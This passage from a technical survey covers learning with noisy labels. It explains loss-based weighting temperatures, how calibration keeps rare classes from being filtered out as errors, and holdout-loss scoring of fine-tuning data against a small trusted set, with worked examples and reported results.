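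A batch of ten examples might contain eight easy ones with a loss of 0.2 each, a difficult but correctly labelled one with a loss of 2.0, and a mislabelled one with a loss of 2.5.

| | Each easy example | Difficult, right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| $\tau=5$ | 10.7% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| $\tau=0.5$ | 12.4% | 0.34% | 0.13% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong label and the difficult example both have almost no influence. At 5, both keep most of their weight. When their losses are this close, the formula cannot heavily down-weight the wrong label without doing the same to the difficult example. The ratio of their weights is $e^{0.5/\tau}$, which is 2.7 at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.1 at 5.

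The wrong label also affects training more than a weight of 6.8% suggests, because its gradient at the output is about five times that of an easy example (0.92 against 0.18). With equal weights, its gradient is 63% as large as those of the eight easy examples combined. A temperature of 5 reduces this to 40%, and a temperature of 0.5 reduces it to less than 1%.

The best temperature depends on the noise rate for the same reason as a cut-off. If wrong labels have a loss $\Delta$ higher than right ones, their share of the total weight is

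$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)e^{\Delta/\tau}}.$$

If the scores of wrong and correct labels differ by 2.3 and the temperature is 5, wrong labels that make up 40% of the data still get 30% of the weight, and wrong labels that make up 5% get 3%. The higher noise rate needs a lower temperature, even if that also reduces the weight of some difficult examples. Since the weights in each batch add up to 1, a batch with only wrong labels would not be down-weighted overall.

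Some methods put a limit on how far a weight can fall. *ReSURE* (2025), a method for fine-tuning on conversations, leaves examples below a cut-off $C$ at full weight and gives the others

$$w=\max\!\left(\epsilon,\;e^{-(\ell-C)/C}\right).$$

The cut-off is one standard deviation above the average loss. For the ten examples above, the cut-off would be 1.44, and the formula would give the difficult example a weight of 0.68 and the mislabelled one 0.48, compared with 1 for the easy ones. The floor $\epsilon$ is the 5th percentile of the weights in the batch. In validation tests, a floor at the 1st percentile down-weighted difficult but valid examples too much, while floors at the 10th and 25th suppressed too little noise. Other schemes rescale the scores linearly between the smallest and largest in the batch.

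### When temperature changes the ranking

In the weight formula, temperature changes how much the weights differ but never their order, since a higher loss always means a lower weight. Developers often also divide a model's logits by a temperature before turning them into probabilities. They do this to improve calibration, the agreement between the model's confidence and its accuracy. With three or more classes, this scaling can change which of two examples has the more suspicious label.

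For an example with label $y$, let $g_k=z_y-z_k$ be the gap between the label's logit and that of another class $k$. The loss at temperature $\tau$ is then

$$\ell_\tau=\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq y}e^{-g_k/\tau}\Big).$$

With two classes there is only one gap. A larger gap gives a lower loss at every temperature, so the order never changes. With three classes, compare example A, with gaps of 0 and 10, and example B, with gaps of 1 and 1:

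| | Gaps | Loss at $\tau=1$ | Loss at $\tau=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 0 and 10 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Example B | 1 and 1 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

The model rates example A's label and one other class about equally likely, and the third class very unlikely. It rates example B's label slightly more likely than either alternative. A looks more suspicious at temperature 1 and B does at temperature 5, with the order changing at about 1.44.

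At low temperatures, the loss depends mostly on the smallest gap, because the strongest rival dominates the sum. At high temperatures, it is approximately $\log c-\frac{1}{c\tau}\sum_k g_k$ for $c$ classes, so only the total of the gaps matters. A therefore has the higher loss at low temperatures, because its smallest gap is 0 and B's is 1, but B has the higher loss at high temperatures, because its total is 2 and A's is 10. Because the ranking can change in this way, changing this temperature can change a detector's AUC on a task with many classes, but not on one with two.

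### Two temperature sweeps in language models

Two fine-tuning studies tried several temperatures for their weights. Neither added wrong labels to clean data, so they show how temperature affects the final model but not how well the weights identify errors.

Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, trained small language models on reasoning written by GPT-3.5. Some of this reasoning reaches the right answer without supporting it. Their method, CoPeD, uses the average loss on the reasoning, $L_r$, and on the answer, $L_a$, to compute

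$$w_i\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{L_r+L_a+|L_r-L_a|}{\tau}\right).$$

The sum $L_r+L_a+|L_r-L_a|$ is always twice the larger of the two losses, so the formula weights an example by whichever of its reasoning or answer has the higher loss, even though the last term is meant to penalise reasoning and answers that do not fit together. A temperature of 5 in CoPeD is equivalent to a temperature of 2.5 applied to the larger loss.

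Xie and colleagues tested LLaMA2-7B on held-out questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 27 difficult reasoning tasks. CoPeD also trains the model to correct faulty reasoning, and with that task but no weighting the accuracy was 63.1%. Weighting gave these results:

| Temperature | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH accuracy | 64.8% | 69.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 66.1% |

All five temperatures gave higher accuracy than no weighting. Accuracy was lower at both ends of the range, as expected if a low temperature discards useful difficult examples and a high one makes the weights almost equal. The sweep does not show which of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 is best, because a fifth of BBH is only about 1,300 questions, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.3 points.

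The headline result for LLaMA2-7B is also 69.8%, from the same questions. Its 6.7-point gain from weighting may be slightly too high because it is the best of five attempts on the test set. At the same temperature, weighting gained Mistral-7B only 0.8 points. Weighting lowered LLaMA2-7B's scores on two sets of school science questions, from 72.6% to 71.1% on the easier set and from 55.1% to 52.3% on the harder one.

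The temperature mattered much less in GRAIT, a method from Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, that teaches a model to answer "I don't know". It replaces the answer to a training question with this refusal if the model's correctness score on the question is below a cut-off of 0.5. Too much of this training makes the model refuse questions it can answer, so GRAIT weights each refusal example by

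$$w_i=\frac{e^{I_i/\tau}}{\text{average of }e^{I_j/\tau}}.$$

The score $I_i$ is high when the example's gradient pushes the model to refuse unknown questions more than known ones. Examples with higher scores get higher weights here, and the average weight is 1.

Zhu and colleagues measure the outcome with a truthful helpfulness score, which is the percentage of right answers minus a penalty for wrong ones. The penalty is set so that the original model scores zero. For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, each percentage point of wrong answers lowers the score by about two points.

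| Temperature | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 36.6 | 36.4 | 36.5 | 35.9 | 35.5 | 35.5 |

At a temperature of 1, the weights are almost equal, and the score matches the unweighted version's 35.5. The scores differ by at most 1.1 points on a test of 1,540 questions, which could be due to chance. Raising the cut-off for replacing answers from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the score by a similar amount, from 37.4 to 36.3.

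The useful temperatures for GRAIT are about a hundred times lower than for CoPeD because GRAIT's scores are on a smaller scale. A score difference of 0.1 between two examples changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of only 1.1 at a temperature of 1, but by 7.4 at 0.05. A temperature from one paper is therefore a useful guide for another method only if the two methods' scores have a similar spread.

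### Tuning on clean data

Experimenters often choose the cut-off or temperature that gives the best accuracy on clean validation data, which the method is supposed to do without. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) points out that many CIFAR-10 experiments tune on 10,000 clean images. Delora's TREC experiments used 500 validation questions and 4,952 training questions. A developer with that many trusted labels could also train on them or use them to judge the rest of the data, so a fair comparison should give every method the same clean examples.

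*When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) repeated its experiments with clean validation labels for tuning and early stopping, and most methods improved. Results obtained this way show what a method can do with well-chosen settings, but a developer who has only noisy labels may not find those settings.

Noisy validation labels can work when the errors are random flips. If a model's true accuracy is $a$, the noise rate is $\rho$ and there are $c$ classes, its expected accuracy on the noisy labels is

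$$a(1-\rho)+(1-a)\frac{\rho}{c-1}.$$

Accuracy measured on noisy labels rises with true accuracy $a$ as long as the right label is more common than each wrong one. Given enough data, the model that scores best on noisy labels is therefore also the best on clean ones. But noise shrinks the differences between models. With two classes and 40% noise, a one-point difference in true accuracy becomes 0.2 points, and detecting it takes about 25 times as many validation examples.

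The formula fails if the model learns to repeat the labellers' errors, as it did on TweetNLP. *crowd-hpo* (2025) describes one remedy from earlier work, which penalises models that fit false patterns by adding simulated noise to the training labels but leaving the validation labels unchanged. It also reports that none of the studies it reviewed had systematically tuned methods on noisy validation labels from crowd workers.

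According to *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), comparisons usually give each method one set of parameters for all noise rates and types. In one of the paper's comparisons, every method gets the same search budget on noisy validation labels, but the search uses only random flips at a 40% noise rate. Such a test puts a method at a disadvantage at every other rate if its best setting varies with the noise rate.

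## Rare classes mistaken for errors

A model's predictions are usually less confident for the classes with the fewest training examples. Correctly labelled examples of a rare class can therefore look as suspicious as mislabelled ones, and a developer who removes them deprives the model of most of what it could have learned about that class.

Chibane and colleagues demonstrate this with two moons, a toy dataset in which each class forms a crescent of points. They drew 90 points from one crescent and 10 from the other, then flipped five labels in each class. A detector based on AUM, which averages the model's margin over training, flagged every example of the rare class as suspect and none of the common class. When they calibrated the model first, the ten most suspect points came from both classes and included points from the rare class mislabelled as common.

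After the flips, ten points carry the rare label, and five of these labels are wrong. If the uncalibrated detector flags exactly these ten points, its precision and recall are both 50%. Deleting all ten would leave no examples with the rare label.

### Why rare labels look suspicious

Early in training, a model may have learned little more than how common each label is. On the two moons, it would give every point a probability of 0.9 for the common label and 0.1 for the rare one. The margin is then 0.8 for every point with the common label and −0.8 for every point with the rare one, whether the label is right or wrong. The model learns the crescents later, but AUM still includes these early margins in its average.

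Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, explain why rare classes are learned late. Each training step follows the sum of the two classes' gradients, and at first the common class contributes far more. Let $C$ be the length of the common class's gradient divided by that of the rare class, and $\alpha$ the angle between them. A small step lowers the loss on the rare class only if

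$$1+C\cos\alpha>0.$$

Early in training, $C$ is roughly proportional to the imbalance. If $C$ is 60, the condition fails once the angle exceeds about 91 degrees, so even a slight conflict between the classes makes the model worse on the rare one. In an experiment with 60 common examples for every rare one, the model at first recognised only the common class. Scaling the two gradients to the same length removed this initial drop in accuracy on the rare class when each step used the whole dataset. Scaling was not enough with small batches, because the few rare examples in a batch give an unreliable gradient direction.

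Detectors should, however, flag rare labels somewhat more often, because those labels are more often wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples belong to a rare class, the rest belong to a common one, and 10% of each class's labels are flipped. Then 90 rare examples keep their label, but 90 common examples are now labelled rare, so half of the rare labels are wrong, compared with only 10 of the 820 common labels. *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data* (2022) reports that rare classes have higher noise rates and that the loss does not separate their correct labels from their incorrect ones. A good detector should therefore remove a larger share of the rare labels than of the common ones, as long as the labels it removes are incorrect.

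### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among all the messages to which a calibrated spam filter gives an 80% probability of spam, about 80% are spam. In symbols, if $\hat p_c(x)$ is the model's probability for class $c$, then

$$P\big(y=c \mid \hat p_c(x)=q\big)=q$$

for every class $c$ and probability $q$. A model that is underconfident about a rare class breaks this rule, for example by giving a probability of 0.3 to messages of which 70% are spam.

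Chibane and colleagues correct the probabilities with one of two standard methods, both of which use labelled examples held out from training. Platt scaling passes the model's output $s$ through an S-shaped curve,

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}},$$

and chooses the slope $a$ and shift $b$ that best fit the held-out labels. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher output never means a lower probability, and fits a series of steps that never go down. Suppose four equal groups of messages, in order of rising confidence, contain 10%, 40%, 30% and 80% spam. Isotonic regression merges the middle two and gives both a probability of 35%.

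Either method can change which labels look wrong. In this invented example, the filter underestimates $p$, the probability that a message is spam, and Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1 and adds 1.7. Trust in a label is the probability that the model assigns to it.

| Message | Model's probability of spam | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam labelled "spam" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
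| Spam labelled "legitimate" | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Before calibration, the correct label looks more suspicious than the wrong one. The shift applied in calibration reverses the order because it raises trust in every "spam" label and lowers trust in every "legitimate" one. Chibane and colleagues suggest temperature scaling for deep networks, but it has no shift, so it would leave the ranking unchanged with two classes and a single model.

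Training on more copies of the rare-class examples would also raise the model's confidence in that class, but can raise it too far. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of methods that rebalance training data, explains that a model trained on equal numbers of each class makes predictions as if the classes were equally common in use, and so overestimates the probability of the rare one. A detector built on such a model would be more likely to miss examples wrongly labelled as the rare class. According to *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), one step of Platt scaling or isotonic regression corrected the overestimate in every case it measured, so a model trained on rebalanced data still needs calibration.

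### Results on nineteen datasets

Chibane and colleagues tested calibration on the 19 text and tabular datasets that George and colleagues had used, with labels from hand-written rules. The noise rates ranged from 3% to 50%. They compared four detectors: AUM, small loss, the score used in confident learning, and "consensus". The confident learning score is the average probability that models give to the label of an example they did not train on, and consensus is the share of those models that predict the label. They computed AUM from probabilities instead of raw outputs because only probabilities can be calibrated.

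For each detector, they trained linear models with many settings and calibrated them on half of a clean validation set. They then removed between 10% and 90% of the training examples, starting with the least trusted, and trained a new model on the rest. They used the version with the lowest loss on clean validation data for the final test.

Without calibration, the detectors removed examples from rare classes faster than examples overall. A class counted as rare if it made up less than $1/C$ of the data, where $C$ is the number of classes. With either calibration method, the detectors removed examples from rare and common classes at about the same pace. The table shows on how many datasets calibration improved the final model's test loss, left it unchanged or made it worse.

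| Detector | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| AUM | 14 / 3 / 2 | 15 / 3 / 1 |
| Confident learning's score | 14 / 2 / 3 | 12 / 3 / 4 |
| Consensus | 12 / 5 / 2 | 13 / 3 / 3 |
| Small loss | 16 / 2 / 1 | 14 / 2 / 3 |

All eight improvements were statistically significant. A simpler adjustment, which shifts the probabilities so that every class has the same average, did not change the test loss for AUM or small loss on any dataset. George and colleagues had earlier tried filtering each class separately, for example by keeping the most trusted half of each class, and found no clear benefit.

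The improvement from isotonic regression varied widely between datasets. On Amazon reviews, it lowered the test loss with AUM from 0.58 to 0.34, close to the 0.33 of a model trained only on correct labels. On a set of text messages, about 90% legitimate and the rest spam, the loss with AUM was 0.13 with or without isotonic regression, the same as with no filtering.

The text messages are the paper's real-data example of the rare-class problem. The five labels that uncalibrated AUM ranked as most likely to be wrong were all "spam", but only two of them were errors. After calibration, three of the top five were errors, and four of the five labels were "legitimate", including those on two advertisements for a free phone that the rules had missed. Finding more real errors at the top of the list evidently does not necessarily improve the model, especially when only 3% of the labels are wrong.

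Another possible cause of the large gain on Amazon reviews is that the calibration labels were clean, so they contain information about the rules' mistakes as well as the model's. For example, if the rules label too many reviews positive, calibration on clean labels lowers the probability of "positive" and makes the rules' positive labels look less trustworthy. That would help even if the two classes were equally common.

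### Two skin conditions that disappear

In medical images, the rare classes are often the ones that matter. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for noisy labels with plain training on seven medical datasets. One of the datasets, DermaMNIST, has 10,015 skin photographs in seven classes. *Multi-class Skin Cancer Classification Architecture Based on Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2023) reports that 6,705 of them show ordinary moles (nevi), 1,113 melanomas, 142 vascular lesions and 115 dermatofibromas (benign growths).

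Ma and colleagues trained a network on the clean test images and used its predictions to choose plausible wrong labels for the training images. The table gives the accuracy of some methods on the test images, averaged over the last five epochs. DISC selects examples by the model's confidence and corrects some of the labels it rejects. CDR trains on every example but restricts the parameters that seem to be fitting noise.

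| Method | 20% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 80.0% | 55.4% |
| Co-teaching | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| DISC | 79.5% | 68.2% |
| CDR | 82.0% | 57.8% |

With 20% noise, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two minority classes early in training and ended with zero accuracy on both. The benchmark lists these classes only by number, but they are probably dermatofibromas and vascular lesions, the two smallest. Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled moles. DISC likewise discarded every correctly labelled example of one of the two minority classes.

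The losses explain these choices. For moles, correct labels had clearly lower losses than wrong labels in the dataset as a whole. For the smaller classes, some correct labels had higher losses than wrong ones, and in the two classes that disappeared, correct labels had higher losses than most wrong labels. Keeping only the examples with the lowest losses therefore removed correctly labelled examples that these classes needed.

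Class size alone could produce this pattern. A network that had learned only how common each condition is would have a loss of 0.4 on the label "mole", 2.2 on "melanoma" and 4.5 on "dermatofibroma". A mole wrongly labelled "melanoma" would then have a lower loss than a correctly labelled dermatofibroma. At 20% noise, Co-teaching drops the 26 or so images with the highest loss from each batch of 128, and a batch contains only one or two dermatofibromas on average. Once the dermatofibromas are dropped, the network stops training on them and their losses stay high.

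At 50% noise, Co-teaching's overall accuracy was ten points higher than that of plain training, but its accuracy was lower in most classes. The overall gain came from moles, which make up two-thirds of the photographs.

DermaMNIST differs from the balanced datasets in more than its class sizes, so Ma and colleagues also tested the effect of imbalance directly. They took PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes of similar size, and removed images until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest. With 20% noise, Co-teaching and DISC beat plain training in every class of the original set. In the unbalanced version, their overall accuracy was higher (87.6% and 88.2%, against 82.5% for plain training), but they did worse than plain training on the minority classes. CDR, which does not select examples, beat plain training in every class of both versions. The unbalanced set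 is also about a quarter of the size of the original, so results on the small classes reflect their low number of images as well as their small share of the set.

The same failure occurred with real labelling errors. DRTiD contains photographs of the retina that community health workers graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-grade scale, from normal to the most advanced stage. Co-teaching did about as well as plain training on the first three grades but failed completely on the two most severe. On Kaggle DR+, a larger set with the same grades, Co-teaching recognised only normal eyes, yet its overall accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 65.6% for plain training.

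### A separate threshold for each class

Ma and colleagues propose MedSSL, a set of three changes to methods such as DISC and DivideMix. MedSSL slightly softens the training targets during the first epochs (label smoothing). This replaces DivideMix's penalty on confident predictions, which delays learning of the rare classes. MedSSL also adds a second loss term that makes training on the selected examples less sensitive to wrong labels. Finally, it gives each class its own confidence threshold, so an example of a small class can qualify with lower confidence.

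The threshold depends on the logarithm of the class size. With $n_k$ examples in class $k$, its position between the smallest and largest class is

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\log(n_k/n_{\min})}{\log(n_{\max}/n_{\min})}.$$

With the skin dataset's counts, melanoma would be at 0.56, just over halfway, although it has only a sixth as many images as moles. (The printed formula for the threshold itself gives the smallest class the limit meant for the largest.)

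This table shows accuracy on the three datasets with real labelling errors. The first number in each cell is the average over the last five epochs, and the second is for the epoch that did best on noisy validation labels. CheXpert consists of chest X-rays with labels extracted automatically from radiologists' reports.

| Dataset | Plain training | DISC | DISC with MedSSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRTiD | 46.4 / 59.4 | 45.2 / 44.3 | 57.2 / 58.2 |
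| Kaggle DR+ | 65.6 / 67.2 | 54.0 / 53.9 | 68.5 / 68.9 |
| CheXpert | 37.1 / 34.3 | 31.4 / 33.6 | 40.7 / 41.2 |

The changes improved DISC considerably, but DISC had started below plain training. On DRTiD, a plainly trained network stopped at the right epoch was still slightly better than the modified DISC. Ma and colleagues call the improvements marginal. They changed all three parts at once and give no per-class accuracies for the modified methods, so it is unclear how much the thresholds contributed or whether accuracy on the rare classes recovered.

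### How overall accuracy hides a missing class

Overall accuracy counts every test image equally, so a small gain on a common class can outweigh the complete loss of a rare one. Here is an invented test on 1,000 skin photographs, before and after a detector filters the training data:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Moles right | 810 of 900 (90%) | 864 of 900 (96%) |
| Melanomas right | 48 of 80 (60%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |
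| Dermatofibromas right | 12 of 20 (60%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Overall accuracy | 87.0% | 90.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70.0% | 50.3% |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies for each class, so every class has the same weight. Here it falls by almost 20 points while overall accuracy rises by 3.8. *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) also weights every class equally in its evaluation. Balanced accuracy can still hide the loss of one class if there are many others, so the accuracy of the worst class is worth reporting too.

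Test loss, the main measure in Chibane and colleagues' experiments, is also an average over examples. They also report balanced accuracy, which calibration improved significantly for all four detectors. On the text messages, where test loss hardly changed, Platt scaling raised balanced accuracy from 84% to 90% with the small-loss detector but left it at 84% with AUM.

Detection should also be measured class by class. Ma and colleagues measure the clean ratio, the share of selected examples whose labels are right, and the coverage ratio, the share of all correctly labelled examples that a method selects. In DermaMNIST, the two smallest classes make up only 2.6% of the images. A method could therefore select no images from either class and still have an overall coverage of about 97%. Calculating coverage for each class would reveal the problem, because it would be zero for both.

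These measures require true labels, which a developer may not have. Without them, a developer can still compare each label's share of the data before and after filtering, which would reveal that a class had almost disappeared. George and colleagues made this comparison and found that most detectors increased the class imbalance. However, the comparison cannot show whether the removed examples were mislabelled, and in a rare class many may be.

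Results for a rare class are also imprecise. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) points out that a class with very few examples remains a small-sample problem, however large the dataset. DermaMNIST has 2,005 test images, of which about 23 should be dermatofibromas, so one image changes that class's accuracy by more than four percentage points.

### Does calibration need trusted labels?

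Calibration uses labelled examples that the model has not trained on. If those labels must be correct, a developer needs clean data, which the detector was supposed to make unnecessary.

Chibane and colleagues varied the size of the clean calibration set from ten examples to a thousand. Calibration began to help with a few dozen examples, and the benefit levelled off in the hundreds. Most developers could check that many labels by hand.

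Chibane and colleagues also calibrated detectors on labels made by the same faulty rules as the training labels. The final models were not significantly worse than those from uncalibrated detectors, but the changes were spread evenly around zero. These results support the conclusion that noisy calibration does little harm on average, but not the researchers' stronger conclusion that calibration is beneficial regardless of the noise in the calibration set.

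Even in this test, they used clean validation labels to choose the training settings and how many examples to remove. George and colleagues had found that filtering tuned on noisy validation labels gave no improvement over training on all the examples, and that the best setting was usually to remove nothing.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show why more noisy labels do not solve the problem. Suppose labellers mark a share $b$ of spam messages as spam, and a share $a$ of legitimate ones. Among messages of which a share $m$ is really spam, the share labelled spam is

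$$a+(b-a)\,m.$$

If labellers miss 40% of spam and never mark a legitimate message as spam, a group of messages that is 80% spam will appear to be 48% spam. Adjusting a filter to match these labels would lower its correct spam probability for the group from 0.8 to 0.48, however many messages the developer used. The correct labels on rare spam would then look more suspicious than before.

If $a$ and $b$ are known, subtracting $a$ and dividing by $b-a$ undoes the error, which here turns 48% back into 80%. Hanada and Futami estimate both values from the answers of two or more labellers, without true labels. Their method covers two classes. It assumes that labellers make mistakes independently and that the chance of a mistake does not vary with the model's score. Rules that react to particular words could easily violate both assumptions. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026)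 reports that another noise-aware method calibrated medical image classifiers about as well as clean validation data did. Neither work tests whether the corrected probabilities improve the detection of wrong labels.

A few dozen clean examples may also be too few for the classes that need calibration most. A random sample of 100 text messages would contain about ten spam messages, but 100 skin photographs would contain about one dermatofibroma. A developer could collect extra examples of the rare class, but would have to down-weight them to match the class's true share of the data. Otherwise calibration would make the model overestimate the probability of the rare class, as training on rebalanced data does.

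## Judging examples against a small trusted set

Developers who have checked a few hundred examples by hand can use them for calibration, and also to test whether learning from a given training example improves the model's predictions on the checked ones. It usually does if the training example is labelled correctly, and usually doesn't if it is mislabelled. Testing this directly takes a separate training run for every example, so researchers have looked for estimates that need less compute.

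### The holdout-loss score

Let $V$ be the trusted set, also called the holdout set, and $D$ the data the model has learned from so far. A candidate example has input $x$ and label $\tilde y$. For a learner that follows the rules of probability exactly, the joint probability of the candidate's label and the trusted labels does not depend on which it learns first:

$$p(\tilde y\mid x,D)\;p(V\mid D,(x,\tilde y))=p(V\mid D)\;p(\tilde y\mid x,D,V).$$

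Here $p(V\mid\cdot)$ is the probability of the trusted labels given their inputs. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{\log p(V\mid D,(x,\tilde y))-\log p(V\mid D)}_{\text{fall in loss on the trusted set}}=\underbrace{\log p(\tilde y\mid x,D,V)-\log p(\tilde y\mid x,D)}_{\text{fall in loss on the candidate}}.$$

The left side is what the developer wants to know, but it requires a new model for every candidate. The right side requires only one extra model, which has learned from both $D$ and $V$ and can score every candidate. The holdout-loss score is therefore

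$$s(x,\tilde y)=\ell_{D}(x,\tilde y)-\ell_{D\cup V}(x,\tilde y),$$

the candidate's loss under the current model minus its loss under a model that has also learned from the trusted set. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, reproduce this derivation from RHO-Loss, a 2022 method by Mindermann and colleagues. It assumes that seeing another input without its label reveals nothing about the candidate's label. Neural networks follow Bayes' rule only roughly, so for them the equality is an approximation.

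Some invented probabilities for three film reviews show how the score behaves:

| Review | Probability of its label, current model | Probability after also learning from the trusted set | Loss now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, right label | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Sarcastic, right label | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.61 | 1.10 |
| Wrong label | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.30 | −0.92 |

Small-loss selection would probably discard both the sarcastic review and the mislabelled one. The holdout-loss score separates them if the trusted set contains enough sarcasm to learn from. It also gives the ordinary review a score near zero, because training on that review would add little to what the model has already learned. A low score can therefore mean that an example is redundant, while a clearly negative score suggests that its label conflicts with the trusted set.

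### Three ways to estimate the score

The model trained on both $D$ and $V$ changes whenever $D$ does, so computing the exact score would require retraining at every step. RHO-Loss instead trains one reference model on the trusted set alone and keeps it fixed, which gives the score $\ell_D-\ell_V$. The reference model isn't trained on the noisy labels, so it cannot memorise them. If the current model has memorised a wrong label and has a loss near zero on it, while the reference model has a loss of 3.2, the score is about −3.2. But the reference model may also have a high loss on correct examples that are unlike those in the trusted set.

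Zhang and colleagues put trusted examples in the prompt instead of training on them. Their in-context approximation is

$$s(x,\tilde y)=\ell(\tilde y\mid x)-\ell(\tilde y\mid x,\text{trusted examples}),$$

with both losses from the current model. It relies on earlier findings that examples in a prompt change a language model's predictions in much the same way as a little training on them. By default, the prompt contains the three trusted examples most similar to the candidate, and the method scores every candidate once, before fine-tuning starts. Scoring later is possible, but a model that has memorised a wrong label might give it a low loss with or without the prompt, which would push the score towards zero.

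In one timing test, the in-context method added 1.5% to the time ordinary fine-tuning takes. RHO-Loss added 10%, mostly because it has to train a reference model. The two methods produced models of about the same quality. Across 24 comparisons, GPT-4o judged answers from models trained with the in-context method to be closer to the reference answers than those from RHO-Loss models between 45.5% and 56.7% of the time.

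A third estimate uses TracIn's dot product of gradients. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2025) points out that this dot product is symmetric. If $g(x)$ and $g(z)$ are the gradients for a training example and a trusted example, a gradient step on either one with a small learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss on the other by about $\eta\,g(x)\cdot g(z)$. We can therefore train briefly on the trusted set, measure how the loss on each training example changes, and get nearly the same score as the one from the Bayesian argument.

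LESS, a 2024 method by Xia and colleagues, adapts TracIn to instruction data. Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, add a correction for the curvature of the loss. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ZOIF*, write the influence of training example $x$ on trusted example $z$ as

$$I(x,z)=-\,g(x)^{\top}H^{-1}g(z),$$

where the matrix $H$ describes the curvature. A negative value means that $x$ helps. The formula holds exactly only for a fully trained model and a very small change in the example's weight.

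Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *GREATS*, apply the gradient idea during training. At each step, their method picks the part of a batch that should lower the loss on the trusted examples most. In a simplified form, the objective for a subset $S$ is

$$U(S)=\eta\sum_{j\in S}g_j\cdot g_V-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big\lVert\sum_{j\in S}g_j\Big\rVert^2,$$

where $g_V$ is the average gradient on the trusted set. The first term rewards agreement with the trusted examples. The second discourages picking many examples that all push in one direction. According to *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, GREATS improves generalisation even with 16 or fewer trusted examples.

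### Max-min weights

Zhang and colleagues turn the scores in each batch into weights between 0 and 1:

$$w_i=\frac{s_i-\min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j-\min_j s_j}.$$

They prefer this to softmax weights, which grow exponentially with the score and can exaggerate the differences between examples. This matters here because the loss on an answer is summed over its tokens, which makes the scores large. For two answers to the same instruction, with scores of 2.0 and 7.5, softmax at a temperature of 1 would have given the second about 235 times the weight of the first. For another pair, with scores of 5.6 and 15.4, the ratio would have been nearly 19,000.

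Max-min scaling and softmax are both sensitive to outliers, but to different degrees. For scores of −0.9, 0, 0.2 and 1.1, the max-min weights are 0, 0.45, 0.55 and 1. Adding an example with a score of 8 reduces the last three to 0.10, 0.12 and 0.22. With softmax at a temperature of 1, the new example would get 99.8% of the total weight.

Max-min weights have no temperature to tune, but they always give one example in the batch a weight of 0 and another a weight of 1. The method therefore drops an example even when every label in the batch is right, and trains on one at full weight even when every label is wrong.

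A low score doesn't always mean a worse answer. In the first pair, the instruction asked for a document's topics, and the high-scoring answer listed them while the low-scoring one summarised the document. In the second pair, which described types of facial recognition, the low-scoring answer was a clear numbered list and the high-scoring one was a single, less orderly paragraph.

### Corrupted reasoning in GSM8K

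Zhang and colleagues tested the method on faulty data using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. They set aside 1,000 training problems as the trusted set and corrupted the solutions to a random 40% of the rest, roughly 2,600 problems. The corruptions included removing the reasoning, shuffling it, and replacing it with reasoning from a weaker model. Removing or shuffling the reasoning can leave the final answer correct, so the experiment tests the method on bad reasoning as well as wrong answers.

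One baseline, one-shot learning, reverses the in-context method by putting the candidate in the prompt and measuring the loss on the trusted examples. The table gives accuracy on the original test problems.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| Original solutions | 81.9% | 83.3% |
| Corrupted data, equal weights | 52.8% | 62.4% |
| Corrupted data, one-shot learning weights | 72.4% | 76.2% |
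| Corrupted data, RHO-Loss weights | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| Corrupted data, in-context weights | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| Best 5% by LESS | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| Best 5% by in-context score | 78.9% | 80.8% |
| Best half of each batch by GREATS | 80.0% | 80.5% |
| Best half of each batch by in-context score | 80.2% | 80.5% |

In-context weights recovered 27 of the 29 points that Llama lost to the corruption, and nearly all of the 21 points that Qwen lost. But the corrupted data had made both models much worse than they were before fine-tuning. With weighted training, Llama scored 4.7 points higher than the original model, and Qwen scored 2.5 points higher. Keeping the best half of each batch left Qwen no better than the original.

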